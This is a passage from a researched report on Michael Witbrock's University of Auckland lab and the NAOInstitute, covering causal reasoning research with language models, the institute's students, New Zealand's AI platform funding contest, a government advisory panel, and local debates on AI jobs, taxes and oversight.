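Here x′ and y′ are what happened, do(x) means setting the cause to x, and each possible background u is weighted by its probability given what happened. In the example, u = 1 has probability 1.

### Independent Causal Language Models

The group's first causal design, Independent Causal Language Models, drew on the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that the processes that produce data work separately, so a change in one should leave the others intact. Gendron and colleagues wanted parts of a language model to be separate in the same way. They used four copies of LLaMA2-7B and trained only small sets of added weights to save computing power.

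One copy acts as a router. It turns the input into lists of numbers that represent its content, and measures how far these are from two cluster centres. Each centre belongs to a specialist module, and the router activates the specialist whose centre is nearer. A shared module processes every input and is meant to learn what is useful across all of them. A final layer combines the internal states of the shared module and the active specialist to predict the next word.

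Training reduces a sum of five quantities:

loss = whole system + 0.1 × shared module + 0.1 × specialist + 0.1 × routing + 0.01 × overlap.

The first three terms measure how badly the whole system, the shared module alone and the active specialist alone predict the right text, so that no module can go unused. The routing term moves the cluster centres towards the inputs. The overlap term estimates the mutual information between modules, which is how much the state of one reveals about the state of another. This is zero if they are independent. The overlap term is needed because the shared module trains with both specialists, and what it learns with one can later influence the other.

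The researchers compared the design with a single LLaMA2-7B fine-tuned on the same data. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The second, third, fifth and sixth rows are out-of-distribution tests.

| Test | Single model, words | Modular, words | Single model, symbols | Modular, symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACRE | 83.2 | 65.3 | 89.1 | 95.0 |
| ACRE, new shapes and colours combined | 83.2 | 66.3 | 88.1 | 93.1 |
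| ACRE, light on more often | 91.1 | 63.4 | 89.1 | 90.1 |
| RAVEN | 99.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| RAVEN, four figures | 67.3 | 70.3 | 74.3 | 70.3 |
| RAVEN, one figure inside another | 67.3 | 51.5 | 19.8 | 22.8 |

The full system won six of these twelve comparisons and lost six, although Gendron and colleagues wrote that the modular design won on most sets. Several of the wins are small, and the team trained each model only once per task. The scores also appear to come from tests of about 100 questions, so a three-point lead would mean about three questions.

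The worst losses, on the text version of ACRE, seem to come from combining the modules. On the first test, the shared module alone scored 89.1% and the specialist module alone scored 87.1%, but together they scored 65.3%. In additional experiments, other ways of combining them scored between 84% and 92%.

The modules did not become independent either. The overlap estimate fell almost to zero in training, but the modules' internal states remained correlated, and more so at test time. Independent quantities have no correlation, so the estimate, which used small batches of inputs, must have missed some of the overlap. Gendron and colleagues concluded that all the modules still relied on general abilities from LLaMA2's original training. The router had also sent words to one specialist and symbols to the other, sorting the inputs by format, which has little to do with the mechanism behind a problem.

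Separate modules did reduce forgetting in one case. After training on ACRE and then on RAVEN, the single model scored 37.6% on the symbolic version of ACRE, while the modular model scored 90.1%. On the text version, both forgot nearly everything, with the single model scoring 7.9% and the modular model 8.9%.

### What-if questions from news articles

The group's next two projects gave an unmodified language model an explicit causal model to work with. The group collaborated on them with Jože Rožanec of the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia, who had worked on strategic foresight, the practice of preparing for plausible futures. They chose news about oil prices as their subject, partly because those prices affect the use of green energy.

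In *Counterfactual Causal Inference in Natural Language with Large Language Models*, Gendron, Witbrock and colleagues (2024) use a language model to turn an article into a causal graph. A sentence blaming travel restrictions for falling airline revenues would produce an arrow from "travel restrictions" to "airline revenues". The graph also includes each variable's current value and the model's guesses at hidden causes. To answer a what-if question, the system follows the three steps above, but without an equation like Y = 2X + U. The language model estimates the hidden causes from their effects, and the program changes the chosen variable. The language model then predicts each affected variable from its direct causes alone, and a person can check each prediction.

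The team tested the method on Cladder, a set of artificial yes-or-no puzzles with three or four variables, where guessing gives 50%. With GPT-4o it scored 52.3%. Supplying the correct graph raised the score to 60.5%, which still left about four in ten answers wrong. An earlier GPT-4 scored about the same with an ordinary prompt (59.8%) and slightly higher with CausalCoT, a prompt that guides it through causal reasoning (62.3%). The method did not improve accuracy, but it did help to locate the errors.

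In one puzzle, either drinking coffee or an active background factor leads to a high salary. The background factor is inactive, and the question is what would happen if the person drank coffee. GPT-4o drew the right graph but predicted a low salary, because it treated "or" as "and". Gendron and colleagues concluded that prediction was the bottleneck. That is mostly right, but GPT-4o gained eight points when given the correct graph, so mistakes in its own graphs mattered too.

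For real news, the researchers gave only illustrative examples. Given an article on the pandemic, oil prices and Malaysia's economy, the system predicted that the economy would have done better if the pandemic had been mild and the government had not changed. That is plausible but can't be checked, because the scenario never happened. The researchers asked the language models to rate the plausibility of graphs the models themselves had produced, which is weak evidence.

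### Causal Cartographer

Gendron, Rožanec and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Cartographer*, found a way to obtain reference answers for causal questions. A language-model agent used 500 news events from 2020 to build a single network of 975 variables and 1,337 causal links. Before adding a variable, it searched the network for similar ones, so that articles on the same subject would share variables. The network stores each variable's value in each article, and 37% of the variables appear in more than one article.

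Two articles can then supply a counterfactual question and its answer. In a simplified example, demand and output alone determine the oil price. Both articles describe weak demand, but producers cut output only in the second, where the price rises. The question is what would have happened to the price in the first article if producers had cut output, and the second article gives the answer. The test withholds the shared fact, weak demand, so the system has to infer it from other facts in the first article. The researchers proved that this method gives the true counterfactual answer if the listed causes fully determine the result.

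They built 400 questions, some counterfactual and some observational, and compared their step-by-step agent with CausalCoT. The agent was only slightly more accurate on true-or-false questions and questions about trends. On counterfactual questions with numerical answers, the agent's errors were much smaller than CausalCoT's with OpenAI's o3-mini and about the same with GPT-4.1. On observational questions with numerical answers, CausalCoT did better with o3-mini.

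The main claimed benefit is up to 70% lower inference cost (the cost of running the model to answer questions) than CausalCoT. Gendron's website repeats the figure without the baseline. The agent calls the language model several times per question, but each call includes only a variable's direct causes or effects, and fewer calls fail and need repeating. The 70% probably reflects the smallest model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, whose input shrank by 72% and output by 91%. That saving is over a method that timed out without an answer in most of its runs on that model. The comparison leaves out the cost of building the network, though OpenAI's charges for the whole project were about $100.

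The results depend on the network being right, and it could be wrong in several ways. The agent collects causes that articles state or imply, but does not test them. If a journalist mistakes a coincidence for a cause, or someone plants a false story, the error enters the network with the same weight as a well-established link. The language model can misread an article, or miss a hidden cause that affects two variables and makes one seem to drive the other. It can also store one variable under two names, which leaves related findings from different articles unconnected. The paper lists "Crude Oil Prices" twice among the variables that connect the most groups, which may be a misprint or an example of this fault. The order in which the agent reads the articles also changes the result.

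A missing cause would also make the test unreliable. If a war had begun between the two articles about oil and the network did not include it, the second price would reflect both the war and the output cut, so a correct prediction about the cut would count as wrong.

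## Students, partners and the intelligence institute, 2023–2026

Bao, Deng, Hartill and Gendron were all doctoral students when they did their research on reasoning and causality. They also belonged to a larger organisation, the NAOInstitute, which Witbrock founded. He directs it with Gillian Dobbie, a co-author of Gendron's papers.

### An institute for anything that can think

The institute studies natural intelligence, which covers biology and psychology; artificial intelligence, which covers machine learning; and organisational intelligence, which covers sociology and business. According to the University of Auckland's *NAOInstitute*, members want to know how and why individuals, organisations and machines think, and how that knowledge could improve wellbeing. The institute also incorporates tikanga Māori (Māori customs and values) and aims to build lasting relationships with hapū, the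 kinship groups within Māori tribes. Studying organisations fits Witbrock's 2019 argument about complexity, because people already work in groups to get round the limits of one mind.

The institute was running by 2023. AI Forum New Zealand advertised the *Inaugural NAOI Seminar on Artificial Intelligence*, a free afternoon of talks at the Auckland Art Gallery on 2 May that year, with Witbrock among the speakers. The institute's first public symposium, also in 2023, was about fears of automation at work. NAOInstitute's *Our Events* page also mentions hackathons, an annual series of four public lectures, and a day-long symposium in August 2024 on creativity in animals, machines and organisations.

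The NAOInstitute lists SAIL as one of seven affiliated groups. Three others work on computer vision, machine learning, and machine learning for social good. The AI Group at Lincoln Agritech applies AI to farming, and bioDS, a University of Canterbury lab, works on biomedical data. The seventh, the AI Forum, is a national association rather than a research group. Most of these groups have their own heads, so the institute seems to be more of a network than a department.

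The lab and the institute were active in 2025, when the university described Witbrock as director of each. Their status in late 2026 is less certain. The lab's government award closed at the end of 2024, and eleven of the twelve doctoral students on the institute's list had end dates of 2025 or earlier. The lab may therefore have shrunk, but the list may leave out newer students.

### Students and fellows

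Some people at the NAOInstitute did not work for the lab. The institute's list of people includes academics with their own groups and students whom others may have supervised. Witbrock's University of Auckland staff profile lists ten doctoral students. The profile is out of date, since it still includes Deng, who finished in 2023, but it is the better guide to whom he supervised.

Five of the ten, Bao, Deng, Hartill, Neşet Tan and Yonghua Zhu, worked on reasoning over text or answering questions from it. Tan worked with Hartill on retrieval, and Zhu's thesis was on inductive reasoning over several texts. Gendron worked on causality. Among the other four, Qianqian Qi studied how to combine several types of information when generating text, Aaron Keesing classified emotions in speech, and Andrey Borro trained models to choose intermediate goals along an optimal path.

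Stefan Fuchs worked on turning building regulations into rules that a computer can interpret. For example, if a regulation requires a handrail on any stair with more than two steps, a program checking a digital building plan needs the condition (more than two steps) and the requirement (a handrail) as separate items it can compare with the plan. Fuchs used Transformers for this translation, which Cyc's staff had done by hand for common-sense knowledge. He aimed to support the regulators who draft the rules. Keeping a person involved makes sense because a regulation may contain exceptions or words such as "adequate", and a mistranslated rule could lead to approval of an unsafe building.

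Five more students appear on the institute's list but not on Witbrock's profile. Kobe Knowles used ideas from human cognition to help neural networks learn from less data, and Timothy Pistotti used linguistic knowledge to help with languages that have little digital text. Nathan Young tried to explain leading models as approximations of unbounded ideals. Minjung Kim worked on general-purpose models of data that change over time, and Sam Wei worked on watermarks that could protect musicians' copyright from AI. Four of the five started in 2022 or later, so Witbrock's profile may be too old to include them.

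Joshua Bensemann, a research fellow who has since left, applied psychology to deep learning. He wrote a paper with Witbrock, the linguist Jason Brown and another research fellow, Vithya Yogarajan, on whether data alone can preserve an endangered language. According to NAOInstitute's *Our Research*, the paper distinguishes collecting data about a language from preserving knowledge of it. Texts and recordings capture a language at one moment, but its speakers keep using it to express new things. A model trained on them might not recover all the rules and meanings without help from people who know the language and its culture.

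Language models now write fluently in languages with vast amounts of text, so they can evidently learn a good deal of grammar from data. But an endangered language may have few recordings, and once its last speakers have died, nobody can say with confidence whether a model's new sentences are correct.

Witbrock's profile also advertises a doctoral project on gout in Māori and Pacific people. Researchers usually look for genes linked to a condition with genome-wide association studies, which search for statistical links between common genetic variants and a trait. Even the most advanced of these studies in European populations explain less than 7% of the variation in blood levels of urate, the substance that forms crystals in gout. The project would use a Transformer's attention mechanism to find variants that matter in combination. It would also have to correct for the European ancestry of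 its main source of data, which could otherwise make the results misleading for Māori and Pacific people. No thesis on the institute's list has this subject, so the project may never have found a student.

Some of the institute's research had little or no connection to the lab. Michael Merry, Pat Riddle and Jim Warren wrote a paper without Witbrock that defines explainable AI by a model's purpose, its audience and the language of the explanation, so an explanation that satisfies an engineer may be useless to a patient. Witbrock did join Gendron, Dobbie, Knowles and Patrice Delmas, who runs the institute's computer vision group, on a study of meerkats and other social agents. It combined causal inference with graph neural networks, which are designed for data about relationships.

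Gendron is now a senior research scientist at LawZero, a nonprofit created by the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. LawZero is building Scientist AI, a system meant to discover new scientific knowledge and to be safe by design. Gendron still has the interest in causality that he had at Auckland. However, Bengio proposed Scientist AI as an alternative to AI agents, whereas Witbrock and Dobbie wanted to build agents next.

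### The contest for $70 million

The lab's closest link to industry is the AI Forum, which brings together companies, researchers and others interested in AI. The Forum's executive director, Madeline Newman, also heads industry partnerships for the institute. Witbrock sat on the Forum's executive council in 2025, according to IT Brief New Zealand. These ties gave the lab contacts but are not evidence that companies paid for its research or students.

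A much larger partnership took shape in 2025, when the New Zealand Institute for Advanced Technology, a new public research organisation, held a contest to set up a national AI research platform. The government would provide up to $70 million over seven years, or about $10 million a year. Many organisations would share the money, but the yearly amount was ten times the most that the fund that brought Witbrock to Auckland could give one academic's programme.

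More than 100 concepts entered the first round. In December 2025 five of them won $250,000 each to prepare detailed proposals, as the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment announced in MBIE's *Concepts selected for AI Research Platform* (2025). The five were:

- the University of Auckland's platform for AI agents;
- a creative AI institute led by the visual effects company Wētā FX;
- a test site for autonomous systems, led by Earth Sciences New Zealand and Victoria University of Wellington;
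- a platform for farming, fishing and forestry, led by the Bioeconomy Science Institute;
- a platform for AI that works outdoors and in other physical settings, from the universities of Waikato and Canterbury.

Auckland called its proposal "The Aotearoa Agentic AI Platform: A Productivity Multiplier". An AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions, such as searching for data or operating other software. Witbrock said that current agents wait for human input, while the next generation would look for data and observe the physical world without being prompted, in collaboration with people. Dobbie said the platform aimed to increase the productivity of five million people. The first uses would be in health care, robotics and scientific discovery, including new drugs.

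The University of Auckland's *New Zealand AI research platform proposal successful in first stage* quotes both of them but does not name an individual leader. The partners it lists include the engineering consultancy Beca, the telecommunications company Spark, the dairy company Fonterra, the technology company Datacom, and universities in New Zealand and abroad.

The team planned to test agents in large, realistic simulations for reliability, efficiency and "alignment with New Zealand values". Simulations can expose mistakes before they hurt anyone, but the lab's own experiments had shown that a model's accuracy can fall sharply on problems unlike those it trained on. A simulation that left out something important about a hospital or a farm could hide the same weakness. The agents would also learn and maintain themselves, so one that passed its tests might behave differently months later.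 Neither announcement explains how the team would deal with this, or who would decide what New Zealand's values are.

The government does not appear to have chosen a winner. Tech New Zealand expected a decision in the first half of 2026 (*Five AI Research Concepts Selected for National Platform Funding*, 2025), and MBIE expected the platform to begin in July. At the end of March, Waikato and Canterbury were still working on their proposal (University of Waikato, *Waikato-Canterbury team pitches to transform New Zealand’s primary industries with AI*, 2026). On 18 August, the science minister, Penny Simmonds, still described the funder's work on AI as an effort "to formally assess opportunities" (New Zealand Government, *Permanent Chair appointed to New Zealand Institute of Advanced Technology*, 2026).

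The funder officially launched three days later. The New Zealand Government's *New Zealand Institute for Advanced Technology launches in Auckland* (2026) reports that the funder had committed $71 million over seven years to magnets and advanced materials, but says only that it was "progressing" its work on AI. The funder does not seem to have publicly announced a winner by early December. The rules allow it to support several proposals or none, so Auckland may have won nothing beyond the seed money.

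### Advice on AI in government

On 30 June 2025 the Department of Internal Affairs announced an AI Expert Advisory Panel, chaired by Witbrock, to guide public agencies in using AI responsibly (*Government Chief Digital Officer appoints AI Expert Advisory Panel*, 2025). The other members came from Kiwibank, the University of Waikato, the tax department, the consultancy Simply Privacy and New Zealand Story (University of Auckland, *University AI expert Witbrock tapped by government for advice*).

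*GCDO appoints AI panel to guide responsible AI use in public service*, on dns.govt.nz, gives the panel "a pivotal role" in coordinating leadership, standards and the uptake of AI across agencies. Victoria University of Wellington's *Artificial Intelligence* lists the more modest duties of advising the digital officer, helping with communication, and connecting the officer with the wider AI community. In both descriptions, the panel deals with the public service's own use of AI and does not regulate companies that sell AI outside the public service.

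### Jobs, taxes and the demand for complete safety

Witbrock had given no firm date for broad machine reasoning in 2019, but in December 2024 he told the University of Auckland that people should expect AI to transform society over the next five to ten years. His "rough bet" was that AI would keep improving until it was generally more capable than humans at many tasks. In 2025 he told a university staff forum that superhuman minds seemed to be on the way.

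He still rejected the common argument that workers will adapt as they did to earlier technologies. "I think exactly not," he said. This time he also suggested supporting people without jobs by gradually increasing income support or taxing what AI systems produce. New Zealand taxes personal income at up to 39%, and he saw no reason not to take 39% or 40% of the value that an AI system adds in place of a paid worker. He said the work should still cost much less than a person would, but need not be free. He added that he was not an economist.

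A worker paid $100 for a job might keep $75 after tax. If an AI system does the job for $10, the employer saves $90. A 40% tax on that saving raises $36, and the employer still pays only $46. The government gains $11 after losing $25 in income tax, but the worker loses $75. At this rate the tax would protect public revenue much better than it would replace wages. It could pay for generous income support only if AI also made the economy much larger, or if the government taxed AI more heavily than Witbrock suggested.

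His technical hopes were closer to the lab's research. He was most excited about "more reliable kinds of thinking", and gave causal inference as an example. He also wanted AI to learn from data without preconceptions, partly to reduce confabulation, in which a system makes up false information. The two aims conflict to some extent, because inferring causes requires an experiment or a prior assumption as well as data. Gendron's methods all built in such assumptions.

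Witbrock objected to the demand that every application of AI be completely safe before anyone uses it. He argued that people run most existing systems, and that these systems often cause unintended harm, especially to minorities they were not designed for. He added that humans also confabulate all the time. He accepted that critics were right to list the risks of AI, but thought it would be wrong not to weigh them against its enormous potential benefits.

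This is a good argument about a tool that replaces a known human process. If doctors miss a disease in 10% of cases and an AI system misses it in 5%, waiting for a perfect system would harm patients. The comparison is harder when thousands of hospitals use the same system, because one fault could affect all of them at once. The argument is also little help with harms that no existing system causes, such as humans losing control of the superhuman minds Witbrock himself expected to arrive, because there is no past rate to compare against.

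### The case for stronger oversight

In September 2026, after chief executives of AI companies called for international cooperation to slow AI development, New Zealand's Science Media Centre asked local academics for their views. Tribe (2026), in *Should we put the brakes on AI?*, cites recent hacking incidents and a warning from a departing Anthropic employee as part of the background.

Andrew Lensen, an AI researcher at Victoria University of Wellington, said he would love to see a global agreement to slow down but found it hard to imagine in the current political climate. He said countries had protected the ozone layer because a clear alternative existed and action cost relatively little, but had done worse on climate change. Cassandra Mudgway, a law lecturer at the University of Canterbury, also thought an agreement would be difficult, but pointed out that states had agreed to limit nuclear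 technology in similarly tense times. Her example weakens Lensen's, since states accepted some limits on nuclear weapons despite their obvious strategic advantage. Kevin Shedlock, also at Victoria, thought turning back was impossible.

Their proposals for New Zealand were more practical. Lensen wanted a national AI institute with a mandate to oversee how the country uses AI. Mitchell (2026) reports in *New Zealand academics call for AI office as fears grow* that several of the academics thought a government-led body could also coordinate universities, industry and public agencies, and represent the country abroad. Shedlock called for attention to legislation and standards, explainable AI, and the government's obligations to Māori under Te Tiriti o Waitangi, the 1840 treaty between Māori and the British Crown.

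Witbrock made his statements before this debate and did not discuss a global slowdown or oppose a national AI office, so he may agree with much of what the others proposed. Lensen, like Witbrock, saw many good uses for AI and thought New Zealand could set an example in handling it. Shedlock's concern for Māori fits Witbrock's point that existing systems often fail minorities. None of the academics asked for AI to be completely safe, so Witbrock's argument against that demand does not apply to their proposals.

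They differ more clearly on how eagerly to adopt AI. Witbrock told the staff forum that the countries that work out how to integrate AI will probably benefit "most and most rapidly". Lensen noted that New Zealanders are among the heaviest users of AI and among the most distrustful of it, and he welcomed the distrust as a guard against using AI for its own sake. The two views are compatible if caution helps people find the uses that work, but they conflict when checking a system properly delays its adoption.

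Witbrock's plans for taxes and income support concern much stronger AI than today's. Mudgway disagreed with this focus on future capability and wanted more attention to harms that existing tools already cause, such as sexualised deepfakes, which disproportionately target women and girls. This extra abuse is not acceptable just because people also harm each other without AI. Witbrock's panel could do little about it, because its advice covers government agencies, and anyone can make a deepfake with a commercial product.
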